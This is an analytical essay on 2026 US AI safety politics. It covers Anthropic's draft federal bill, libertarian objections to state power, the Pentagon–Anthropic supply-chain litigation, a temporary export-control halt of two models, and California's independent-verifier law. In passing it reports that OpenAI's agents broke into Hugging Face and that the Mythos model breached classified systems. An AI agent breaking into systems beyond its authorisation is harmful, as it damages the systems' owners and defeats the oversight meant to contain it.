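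Townhall prefers liability to audits because liability grows with the harm a product does, while an audit costs a large company almost nothing relative to its size. Townhall also finds it telling that Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doesn't discuss product liability. But three months earlier, in its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that obeying the federal rules should give a company no immunity under state liability law, nor even a presumption in its favour. Anthropic probably would not have proposed this if it wanted the rules as a shield against lawsuits.

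### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft federal law, the AEGIS Act, among members of Congress. The draft would require frontier developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The bill would also let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

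The two figures follow those in California's SB 53, which uses them to describe the risks a company must look for. The draft instead uses them to limit when a court may act, and adds that the danger must be imminent. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), observed that none of the incidents the leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused that much harm. A judge could still act on a risk before any harm occurred, but Commerce would have to show that a disaster on that scale was close.

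Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review each developer periodically. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest, and the history of credit-rating agencies supports the objection. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their bonds. An agency that gave harsh ratings could lose future business, even though no single fee depended on a good rating.

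Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reported that the draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Most of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act covers those subjects. States could still protect children and whistleblowers, and people could still sue under state common law.

In several respects the draft asks less of developers than Anthropic's own framework had in June.

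| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Suggests licensing, a common fund to pay them, and random assignment in high-stakes cases | Registration only; developers may pay them directly |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Options include missing reports and poor evaluations as well as serious risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Risks covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research | The first three |
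| State law | Override it only if federal law matches the framework's strongest measures | Override it on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, pointed out that, by the company's own June standard, this bill shouldn't override any state law.

### Too weak, or a cartel

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gathered the safety advocates' reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, thinks the draft would leave people less protected than existing law does. On his reading, Commerce would have to explain in detail why nothing short of a halt could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would then be required to consider the harm to the developer but not the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin also believes one clause would stop states from suspending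 a dangerous model themselves. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who wrote with Dean Ball about regulating companies instead of models, called the bill "astonishingly bad".

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the bill pretty reasonable and more than other frontier developers had offered. He liked its provisions for continuing audits and access to information. But he found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, and he expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The one good reason he saw for limiting the power to halt models was that a president who disliked a particular company might abuse it.

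The government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models in June 2026, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded from Anthropic's draft bill that the company is terrified of an executive branch that can stop it at will.

Free-market writers have mostly attacked Amodei's September essay, which proposed that developers and governments together limit the pace of AI. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss those limits, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). The American Conservative says the result would be a cartel that stifles new companies. It also doubts the independence of METR, an evaluator Amodei favours,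 because the co-founder of one of METR's funders works at Anthropic and is married to its president. David McGarry argues that the rules would protect Anthropic's market share. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, fears that incumbents with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers.

Calling a coordinated pause a "cartel" has some legal basis. Antitrust law normally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, whatever benefits they claim for the agreement, and Lawfare warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as such an agreement. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves to the pause. Sacks replied that a company needs no antitrust waiver to slow down by itself. He is right, but a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

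Both sets of critics could be right, because a law can be too weak to prevent a catastrophe and still be expensive for newcomers. The draft better fits the complaint that it is too weak. Its high bar for halting a model and its use of evaluators paid by developers would help every company it covered, including Anthropic's rivals. If Anthropic was pursuing its own interests, it seems to have been more worried about the government than about startups.

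Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework in legislative form and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants in law. He argued that the power to halt a model needs a guard against abuse, but that the bar shouldn't be so high that the power is never used. He promised clearer limits on the override of state law, said it was probably time to reconsider the casualty and damage thresholds, and said Anthropic was still looking for ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. He also noted that a court could halt a model's internal use. Mowshowitz welcomed this as a big improvement, but still wants the government to be able to stop a model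 first and argue in court afterwards.

### What the large companies have asked for

If safety rules clearly benefited large AI companies, more of them would be asking for such rules. OpenAI warned California's legislators that SB 53 could become the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to the environmental law that many people blame for the state's housing shortage. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reports that AI companies generally opposed the bill, although it was milder than the vetoed SB 1047 (Albergotti, 2025). Meta put $65 million into politics before the 2026 elections as part of a push against AI regulation, though it later took back $25 million. These companies evidently expected the rules to hurt them more than they would gain from any startups the rules kept out, which makes sense because the strictest duties fall on them and the startups are exempt.

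Anthropic is the main exception, and it could still gain an advantage over other large developers. One reason it gave for supporting SB 53 was that the bill would formalise what it and other developers already did. A company spends little to obey a rule that copies its own procedures, while a rival with a smaller safety team has to hire people. That advantage is a more plausible commercial motive than fear of startups. But Anthropic's support would also make sense if it simply believed in its procedures and wanted everyone to follow them.

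Lobbying totals don't show which of these explanations is right. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but a company would spend more when Congress was considering laws about it, whether it was sincere or cynical.

### Telling a sincere warning from a strategy

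Sacks argued in September that if Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI really found their unreleased models frightening, they should slow down without demanding regulation in return. If they refused, he wrote in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

It's a fairly good test, because a company that wants rules only to hold back its rivals has no reason to hold itself back first. Anthropic has since met part of it. On November 30 it said that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. It also waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.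 Six weeks isn't long, but Amodei calls it very substantial in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Sacks had already explained such restraint less flatteringly, saying that customers want predictable models and developers fear lawsuits.

Amodei gave a longer list of sacrifices in a reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz includes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Its filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate research that competitors advertise their own as more permissive. It also refuses to sell to companies controlled from China. Calvin's counterexamples include the company's huge computing deals, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a revised safety policy that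 dropped its commitment to slow down on its own if it couldn't show the risks were under control.

The biological filters are probably the best evidence of Anthropic's sincerity on either list. Anthropic loses customers every day because of them, and they don't hinder its rivals. The computing deals are weaker evidence. Amodei has always argued that a safety-minded company has more influence when it is in the lead, and a company that believed this would buy the same chips as one that only wanted to win.

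Internal documents would reveal more than public sacrifices. If executives gave their engineers and investors much lower estimates of the danger than they gave Congress, the charge that they exaggerate it would be hard to answer. It would also help to know whether Anthropic would still want strict rules if it fell behind and had no lead for a general slowdown to protect.

The next version of Anthropic's bill will provide some evidence of whom the company is willing to inconvenience. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation that go well beyond the October draft. They include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could be used to help build its successor, and government authority to block models that fail independent tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).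 If the wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does, it would slow the leader most and let others catch up. If every covered developer had to wait after every new model, the companies would tend to stay in their present order. Anthropic could also return to its June proposals and let someone else choose its evaluators and pay them from a common fund.

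## Whether the state is the greater danger

Many libertarians would distrust AI safety laws even if no company stood to gain from them. They fear that officials will take on powers to prevent a catastrophe, keep those powers after the danger has passed, and end up controlling the technology. Dean Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen share this fear, but for that reason they want the government to have a limited role now, so that it doesn't take a much larger one later.

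The economic historian Robert Higgs set out the standard version of this fear in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), arguing that American government grows during wars and depressions and shrinks afterwards, but never to its former size. For example, Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War, and in February 2026 the defence secretary threatened to use it against an AI company. Similarly, when the main export-control law expired in 2001, presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers for 17 years, until Congress passed a permanent replacement.

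Some emergency powers do end. The US government took over the railways in December 1917, during the First World War, and gave them back in 1920, after the war was over. But no peace treaty can remove the threat from hacking software, so an emergency power over AI might never have an obvious end date.

### What governments want

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) accepts that AI companies may be putting the world at risk but argues that governments would make the danger worse. In his view, officials look after their own interests, like everyone else, and they answer to voters in one country at the next election. Most of the people who would suffer from an existential catastrophe live abroad or haven't been born. Tabarrok points to public debt and climate change as cases in which governments willingly pass burdens on to later generations.

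Governments also compete militarily. They regulated nuclear technology strictly but still raced to build bombs, while civilian nuclear power stagnated. Tabarrok similarly expects AI regulation to slow private research but leave governments free to develop autonomous weapons, propaganda and predictive policing, so the worst uses would advance faster than the rest.

Finally, governments do favours for small, well-organised groups. Tabarrok cites a May 2023 congressional hearing on AI at which one senator asked about royalties for local news and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. A third senator quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs.

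Even successful campaigners can lose control of what they win. In the 1970s environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. Tabarrok says it now obstructs clean energy, because oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack. In a later forum comment, Tabarrok added that advocacy for a specific AI rule can backfire too, because other people can use the fear behind it to support bad policies.

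The comparison with environmental law works best against a permit system, where officials must finish their paperwork before a project can start, and opponents can sue over any gap in it. It works less well against California's SB 53, which requires no permits and lets only the attorney general seek penalties.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now heads the AI Futures Project, replied that supporters of AI regulation know that regulation often fails, but support it because they think the alternative is worse. He didn't want more regulation of every kind. At minimum, he wanted companies to be required to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project. This is a good answer to part of Tabarrok's objection, since a public report gives officials no information that their critics lack.

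Another reader asked why anyone would trust companies that care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners care about the future because it affects what they can sell their property for. A retiring farmer won't exhaust his soil in his last season, for example, because the farm would sell for less. But an AI company doesn't own the people it endangers. Its share price will reflect harm to them only to the extent that the company expects to pay for it, and the company can't pay more than it has.

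The AI researcher Richard Ngo was closer to Tabarrok. He said that people who put the chance of doom at 10% had been natural allies of those who put it above 80%, but that the regulation the second group wants might itself cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments are worse than companies at making AI safe. One commenter called extinction preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state. Wei Dai, who said he had arguably lived under totalitarianism, replied that advanced AI makes totalitarianism more likely, which was partly why he supported a pause. Someone who fears tyranny most could therefore support or oppose a pause, depending on whether they think AI or the power to stop it is more useful to a tyrant.

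### Free speech

The First Amendment restricts what American governments can do about speech, including speech by companies. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, But What About the Government?*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, and that this endangers constitutionally protected expression. Policymakers have been quick to limit the companies, and he considers limits on the government equally urgent.

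This argument is strongest where officials punish a company for its opinions. A company that needs the goodwill of the Commerce Department may decide not to criticise it, even if nobody makes a threat. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use their regulatory power to coerce private parties into punishing speech that the officials dislike. Such informal pressure, known as jawboning, is hard to prove because it usually happens in private.

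It is less clear whether a model is itself speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. An appeals court panel agreed in 1999 that the rules violated the First Amendment, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before it did so. Programmers read source code to learn from one another, but hardly anyone reads the billions of numbers in a model's weights, so a court might regard the weights more as a machine than as a book.

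In 1979 a federal judge applied the catastrophe exception even to speech. He stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, largely because a mistaken ruling in the magazine's favour might lead to nuclear war. The government dropped the case six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere.

A restriction also has to fit the danger. Marginal Revolution (2026), Cowen's blog, reproduces a report about a Virginia law that limited children under 16 to one hour a day on social media apps. A federal judge blocked the law, partly because it would have stopped a child from watching a church service longer than an hour on YouTube. A law that suspended a whole model because of its hacking skills might also be too broad, since most people use such models for other things. A rule against helping with cyberattacks would be easier to defend.

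Even disclosure laws can raise the free-speech objection, because they make companies speak. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they test their products for dangerous capabilities, which is closer to a food label than to an opinion on a political controversy. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject rules about misinformation, but a weaker reason to reject the narrow disclosure rules that many safety advocates support.

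### The case for a small role now

Cowen trusts private companies with powerful AI more than he trusts the government, whichever party is in power. But in a March 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, he predicted that a federal government with no say over AI "will lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants "sustainable methods of perpetual interference", which should improve safety somewhat and give officials some control, and a feeling of control, but not too much of either.

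Ball quotes this with approval in *Before Leviathan Wakes*. In his worst case, national-security agencies keep advanced AI for themselves and the people they consider worthy, which would give the government an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and deny everyone else the technology's benefits. He thinks libertarians who deny the danger can at best delay such a takeover and will have no influence over its terms.

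Their argument depends on four premises:

- officials will realise how powerful AI is and want to control it;
- they are less likely to take over if they already have a small role;
- the small role will stay small;
- government control would be worse than whatever the small role costs.

Most libertarians accept the last premise and many accept the first, so the dispute is mainly about the other two. Suppose that if officials have no formal role in AI, there is a 30% chance that they take control of it. A narrow law cuts this to 15%, but if they don't seize control, there is a 10% chance that the law gradually grows into full control. The total risk is then about 24%, and the law is worth having. If the chance of growth is 20%, the total is 32% and the law makes matters slightly worse. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows that Ball and Tabarrok could fear the state equally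 and still disagree about the law.

Cowen thought the government already played a small role. In a column he excerpted on the blog that month, he described an "off the books" system in which the leading companies tell national-security officials about their progress. The companies want to show that their products are reasonably safe, because alarmed officials would go to the president and Congress, and stricter rules would probably follow. He thought this had worked fairly well. He argued that a law passed in 2024 would already have been out of date, because few outsiders worried about AI agents then. But he didn't expect the arrangement to last, and by the time he wrote, the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting in public.

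### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The military had considerable influence over Anthropic before the dispute began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. It also tested each new model before using it.

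In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

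Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with it. Several agencies began cutting off Claude the same day. On the morning of March 4 a senior Pentagon official wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to agreement on a contract. Later that day Anthropic received formal notices under two procurement laws, Section 3252 of Title 10 and Section 4713 of Title 41 of the US Code.

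Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On August 27 the California court struck down the designation made under Section 3252. Congress passed that law in 2010 to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems. It lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems, but it does not let the Pentagon forbid contractors from buying the supplier's products for unrelated work. Judge Rita Lin found that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them, and that Anthropic had no way to alter or shut down Claude once the military was running it.

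On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority held that Section 4713 doesn't require a bad motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic builds restrictions into its models and might use them to prevent work that the Pentagon considers necessary. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

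The difference came partly from wording. Section 3252 refers to an adversary who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Section 4713 includes the phrase "otherwise manipulate". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority read this phrase as "arrange, operate, or control". Nearly every software company does that to its own product. In its October 13 request for a rehearing, Anthropic complained that the court had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach "every government contractor".

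The administration opposed a rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). But the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably rehear this case too.

People who disagree about the catastrophe exception took the same side in court. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Cato filed a brief for Anthropic with two civil-liberties groups, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. Ball joined another brief for the company, along with the Roots of Progress Institute and the Institute for Progress, a pro-innovation think tank. A libertarian can defend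 Anthropic's right to refuse a contract without accepting any of its claims about the dangers of AI. Cowen was less interested in choosing a side and thought everyone would have done better to settle the matter privately.

The dispute supports the first of the four premises but counts against the second. Officials already had contracts, clearances and a chance to test the models, yet they escalated as soon as Anthropic denied them two uses. Ball could reply that the quarrel was about how the government could use AI, not about preventing a catastrophe, so a safety law might have played no part in it. That reply is fair, but it exposes a weakness in Cowen's theory. Giving officials a small role in safety will satisfy those who worry about safety, but Hegseth wanted Claude without the restrictions.

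Anthropic's own warnings may also have encouraged the government. Cowen's blog quotes a writer named Rohit, who argued that an industry that compares its product to nuclear weapons and keeps asking for oversight can't be surprised when the military takes it seriously. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a Trump-aligned think tank urged the appeals court not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI. This is the misuse of fear that Tabarrok predicted. But that doesn't mean Anthropic should have kept quiet, because even without its warnings, officials would presumably have noticed a model that could break into their networks.

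### Approval before release

The government's interest in AI safety grew quickly after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. In June, Senator Mark Warner told colleagues that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, the model had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Experts later qualified such claims, but Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator* says that, inside the administration, advisers who opposed all AI regulation could no longer easily answer security officials who wanted to approve models before release.

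This complicates Tabarrok's prediction that governments would neglect catastrophic risks because most of the harm falls on foreigners and future generations. Governments may well neglect that harm, but they respond quickly to a threat to their own computers.

One proposal was to approve AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, which companies can't sell until officials have judged them safe and effective. The FDA acts under laws passed by Congress. A president can give orders to federal agencies, but he can't create a general licensing system for private software by executive order, and Congress hadn't passed a law on frontier models.

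In June, the White House issued an executive order that offered guidance to frontier developers. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, complains of years of lobbying for regulatory capture and against open models. But its writer, a long-standing critic of overregulation, responded fairly calmly to the order, describing it as promoting AI development while taking security into account.

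Of the three events, the order is the closest to what Cowen wanted, because it gave officials a say without requiring a licence for every model. But a company that knows the government can cut off its customers under another law has a strong reason to accept voluntary guidance. Persuasion reported that OpenAI soon announced it would restrict its newest model to a few organisations approved by the government, and said it was unclear who had the final authority to make such decisions and on what basis.

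There were still no published rules after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Leicht wrote in *Locked Down* that the administration had just refused to publish a long-awaited framework on access to frontier models. He thinks officials are improvising rather than acting out of malice. They often partly reverse what they have done, "but something usually sticks". This is close to Higgs's account of how governments grow. Leicht expects the state to take more control whatever anyone writes, and hopes to steer it towards security measures that spread power instead of concentrating it.

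### Nineteen days without two models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to halt access to two of Anthropic's newest models. Access returned on July 1. The department's powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners in the United States. Such a requirement can work much like a ban for a model that people use online, because the company may be unable to tell which users are foreign.

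The act also exempts most of these decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. Anthropic won in California partly because of those protections. A company could still argue that an export restriction violated the Constitution, but it would have a harder case, and the restriction might end before a court ruled.

Thierer and Chilson objected to the action at the time, and Cato's October complaint about sanctions with few clear limits applies equally to it. Neither criticism depends on the models being harmless. A libertarian may think that a model can hack into hospitals and still want officials to show their evidence, explain what would satisfy them and defend their decision before a judge.

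Ball can reasonably treat the episode as evidence that denying the risk doesn't prevent state intervention. The government stopped two frontier models even though Congress had passed no law on such models. It reversed the decision within three weeks, which fits neither the prediction of an immediate takeover nor the claim that officials never give up control once they have it, though officials kept the power to intervene the same way again.

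| Government action | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First supply-chain designation | Section 3252, a 2010 law on sabotage of military systems | Judge struck it down on August 27 |
| Second supply-chain designation | Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on procurement | Appeals court upheld it on September 25; Anthropic seeks a rehearing |
| June executive order | The president's authority over agencies | Guidance for developers |
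| Halt to two models | Export-control law | Access returned on July 1 |

### Restraint or foothold

Congress wrote both supply-chain laws for limited purposes, and officials stretched them to punish Anthropic, an American company, over a contract. That should worry anyone who expects a narrow AI law to stay narrow. But the limits in one of those laws helped Anthropic win. Judge Lin could compare what Hegseth had done with what Section 3252 allowed, because Congress had said which systems the law covered and what the Pentagon had to do first. When officials act through private conversations, a judge has much less basis for reviewing what they did.

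A new law also does little to restrain the government if it adds a power and leaves the existing ones in place. Suppose Congress let the Commerce Department suspend a model only after a judge had found an imminent danger. Officials who couldn't convince the judge could still use export controls, procurement rules or the Defense Production Act. To work as Ball and Cowen hope, the law would have to make its own procedure the only way to suspend a model, as Anthropic's October draft bill is meant to do. SB 53 can't do this, because a state law can't limit federal powers.

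Safety advocates have a serious objection to an exclusive procedure. If a model were helping attackers shut down hospitals, the government might need to stop it within minutes, before officials could persuade a judge. One compromise would be to let officials act first but make the order expire after a few days unless a court extended it. That would have forced the Commerce Department to defend its June action in public well before July 1. It would also be a better safeguard than a high casualty threshold, because officials could act quickly against a real danger but could not keep a model offline for long without evidence.

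Londono and Ball could both support such a limit, even though Londono's argument doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. But a president would have to sign the law, or Congress would have to override a veto with two-thirds of each house. Few presidents willingly give up powers over a technology that alarms their security advisers. Congress would probably have to offer the president something in return, and the obvious offer is a clear but limited power to deal with catastrophic risks.

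## Forms of oversight offered to sceptics of regulation

Some people who usually oppose regulation say they would accept a narrow law on AI catastrophe, but they often oppose such laws once legislators write them. Peter Salib, a law professor who is himself sceptical of most AI regulation, described this as a puzzle in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025). His examples were Kevin Frazier, who had just criticised New York's RAISE Act, and Dean Ball, who had criticised California's SB 1047. Ball had also joined another law professor, Alan Rozenshtein, in asking Congress to override all state AI laws.

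Salib thinks the sceptics' objections are mostly true but would apply to almost any law, and he doesn't accuse the sceptics of bad faith. Frazier complained that the RAISE Act's penalties were too heavy for small companies and too light for large ones. He also thought words such as "unreasonable" were vague, that the attorney general had too few resources, and that there might not be enough auditors. But every statute has some vague words, and every prosecutor has a limited budget. Salib argues that anyone who rejects a bill for such reasons should be able to describe a better one and show that a legislature might pass it.

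Salib thinks SB 1047 and the RAISE Act were unusually good bills by the critics' own standards. They applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training, let those companies choose their own safeguards, barred private lawsuits and capped the penalties. In June 2025 no American law dealt with catastrophic AI risk, so a first state law couldn't conflict with others. Salib expected nothing from the Trump administration, so defeating an adequate state bill in the hope of a better federal one looked like a poor bet.

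Ball explained his caution in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that September. Rules are hard to change once people have built institutions around them, so he fears that early ones will lock in a mistake. For example, lawmakers might guard against rogue AI but neglect the power of a few giant companies. They might also burden openly published models, which could be the best check on those companies, though Ball admits that such models might turn out to be terrible. He would take small steps now and put off ambitious ones. Frazier's main concern is who makes the rules. He prefers national rules, and in testimony to a House committee he connected the regulation of frontier models with threats to national security and economic stability.

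If SB 1047 had become law, Ball could have cited it as a rule that aged badly. *Radical Optionality* points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model only months after the bill passed the legislature, and apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. The $100 million threshold that Salib praised for sparing startups would have missed it. But missing some models is a much smaller mistake than stopping useful ones from being built, and the law would still have covered the largest American developers. California could also have changed the threshold by passing another bill, though that would probably have taken many months.

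Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later. Ball supported SB 53, partly because the new reasoning models had impressed him. His support answers part of Salib's puzzle, and the bill's passage counts against Salib's prediction that defeating these bills would probably lead to worse law or none. But SB 53 is weaker. It concentrates on transparency, whereas SB 1047 would have made large developers liable for catastrophic harm, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Ball got a law he preferred by waiting, and no catastrophe happened in between, but nobody could have been sure of that when Newsom vetoed the first bill.

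### Private verifiers

One way to win over such critics is to let private organisations do most of the regulator's work. Ball has proposed a version of this, as have Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. The private organisations are usually called independent verification organisations, or IVOs, and the full design works as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, for example that a model must not give useful help to someone making a biological weapon.
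2. It licenses private verifiers, which work out how to test for that outcome.
3. A developer that wants a certificate chooses a verifier, pays it and gives it access to the model.
4. The verifier certifies the model if it passes, and checks again when the developer changes it.
5. The certificate gives the developer some protection if anyone sues over harm the model causes.

The government can take away a bad verifier's licence, and the verifier can withdraw a certificate. Libertarians may like that developers join by choice, that verifiers compete to find cheaper and better tests, and that no official has to decide how to build a model.

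The legal protection can be a strong incentive. In Ball's cyberattack example, lawsuits would cost the company $8 billion on average, so it would spend no more than $4 billion on a precaution that halved the risk. If a verifier required the same precaution in return for complete immunity, the company would save the full $8 billion and would be willing to spend up to that much. But once certified, it would have no financial reason to fix a danger the verifier had missed, and victims could recover nothing from it.

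California at first considered a bill close to this design. The March 2025 version of SB 813 offered immunity from civil suits over harm from certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Another early version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A later draft would have set up a state commission to write minimum standards and stricter advanced standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

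The bill that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 has a state agency write the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for revoking that status (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It contains no immunity, presumption or commission. Hiring an IVO is voluntary. An IVO may charge the company it examines a market rate, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The state Senate approved the final text 37 to 0, which is unsurprising because the law asks little of developers.

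Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a point in the developer's favour. But if the audit found a danger that the developer then ignored, a victim's lawyer could use it against the developer. A companion law, AB 1405, makes auditors keep their reports for at least ten years, so the evidence would probably still exist. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it not to commission an audit, especially if they expected it to find problems.

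AB 1405 also requires anyone who performs certain AI audits in California to register with the state from 2029. This covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or assign someone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company in the previous twelve months.

On September 18, nine days after signing these laws, Newsom ordered officials to speed up parts of the scheme. He also asked for recommendations by November 16 on placing IVOs inside frontier companies and on a government-verifiable "kill switch" for frontier models. This is a strong example for anyone who fears that a small state role will grow, although a request for advice isn't a law. At the federal level, LawAI describes a draft bill that would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing body, run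 an auditing scheme based on independent verifiers.

### Stout's objections

Kristian Stout's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) is a reply to Ball, published on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market. Stout accepts that highly capable AI may be dangerous, particularly for computer security and biology, and he sees some appeal in IVOs. He writes that verification in simulations seems to have pushed companies to fix underlying problems instead of merely defending themselves. But he doubts that the arrangement is as private as it looks, because verifiers need licences, access to secret systems, and the power to demand information and suspend certificates, all of which require the state's backing.

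SB 813 supports Stout's argument, because California avoided creating a powerful new enforcement system by giving verifiers no power to inspect a company that doesn't invite them in. *Radical Optionality* accepts his premise that private verifiers need a capable government behind them, but treats this as a reason to build up the government's expertise. Someone has to decide which verifiers are competent, and an office with little expertise would probably license bad ones.

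Stout also objects that verifiers are paid by the companies they judge. Critics found the same weakness in Anthropic's draft bill. SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, which deals with the crudest form of this conflict, but a company could still choose a more lenient verifier the next year. Assigning verifiers at random would help more, but developers would then have less reason to volunteer.

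His broadest complaint is that IVOs examine whole systems when the danger usually comes from a particular capability and the people who can use it. He would consider closer monitoring of access to the most sensitive capabilities, software that detects suspicious patterns of use, and identity checks like those banks run on new customers. He admits that such checks raise their own concerns. He would combine them with clear rules against specific kinds of misuse and otherwise leave companies alone.

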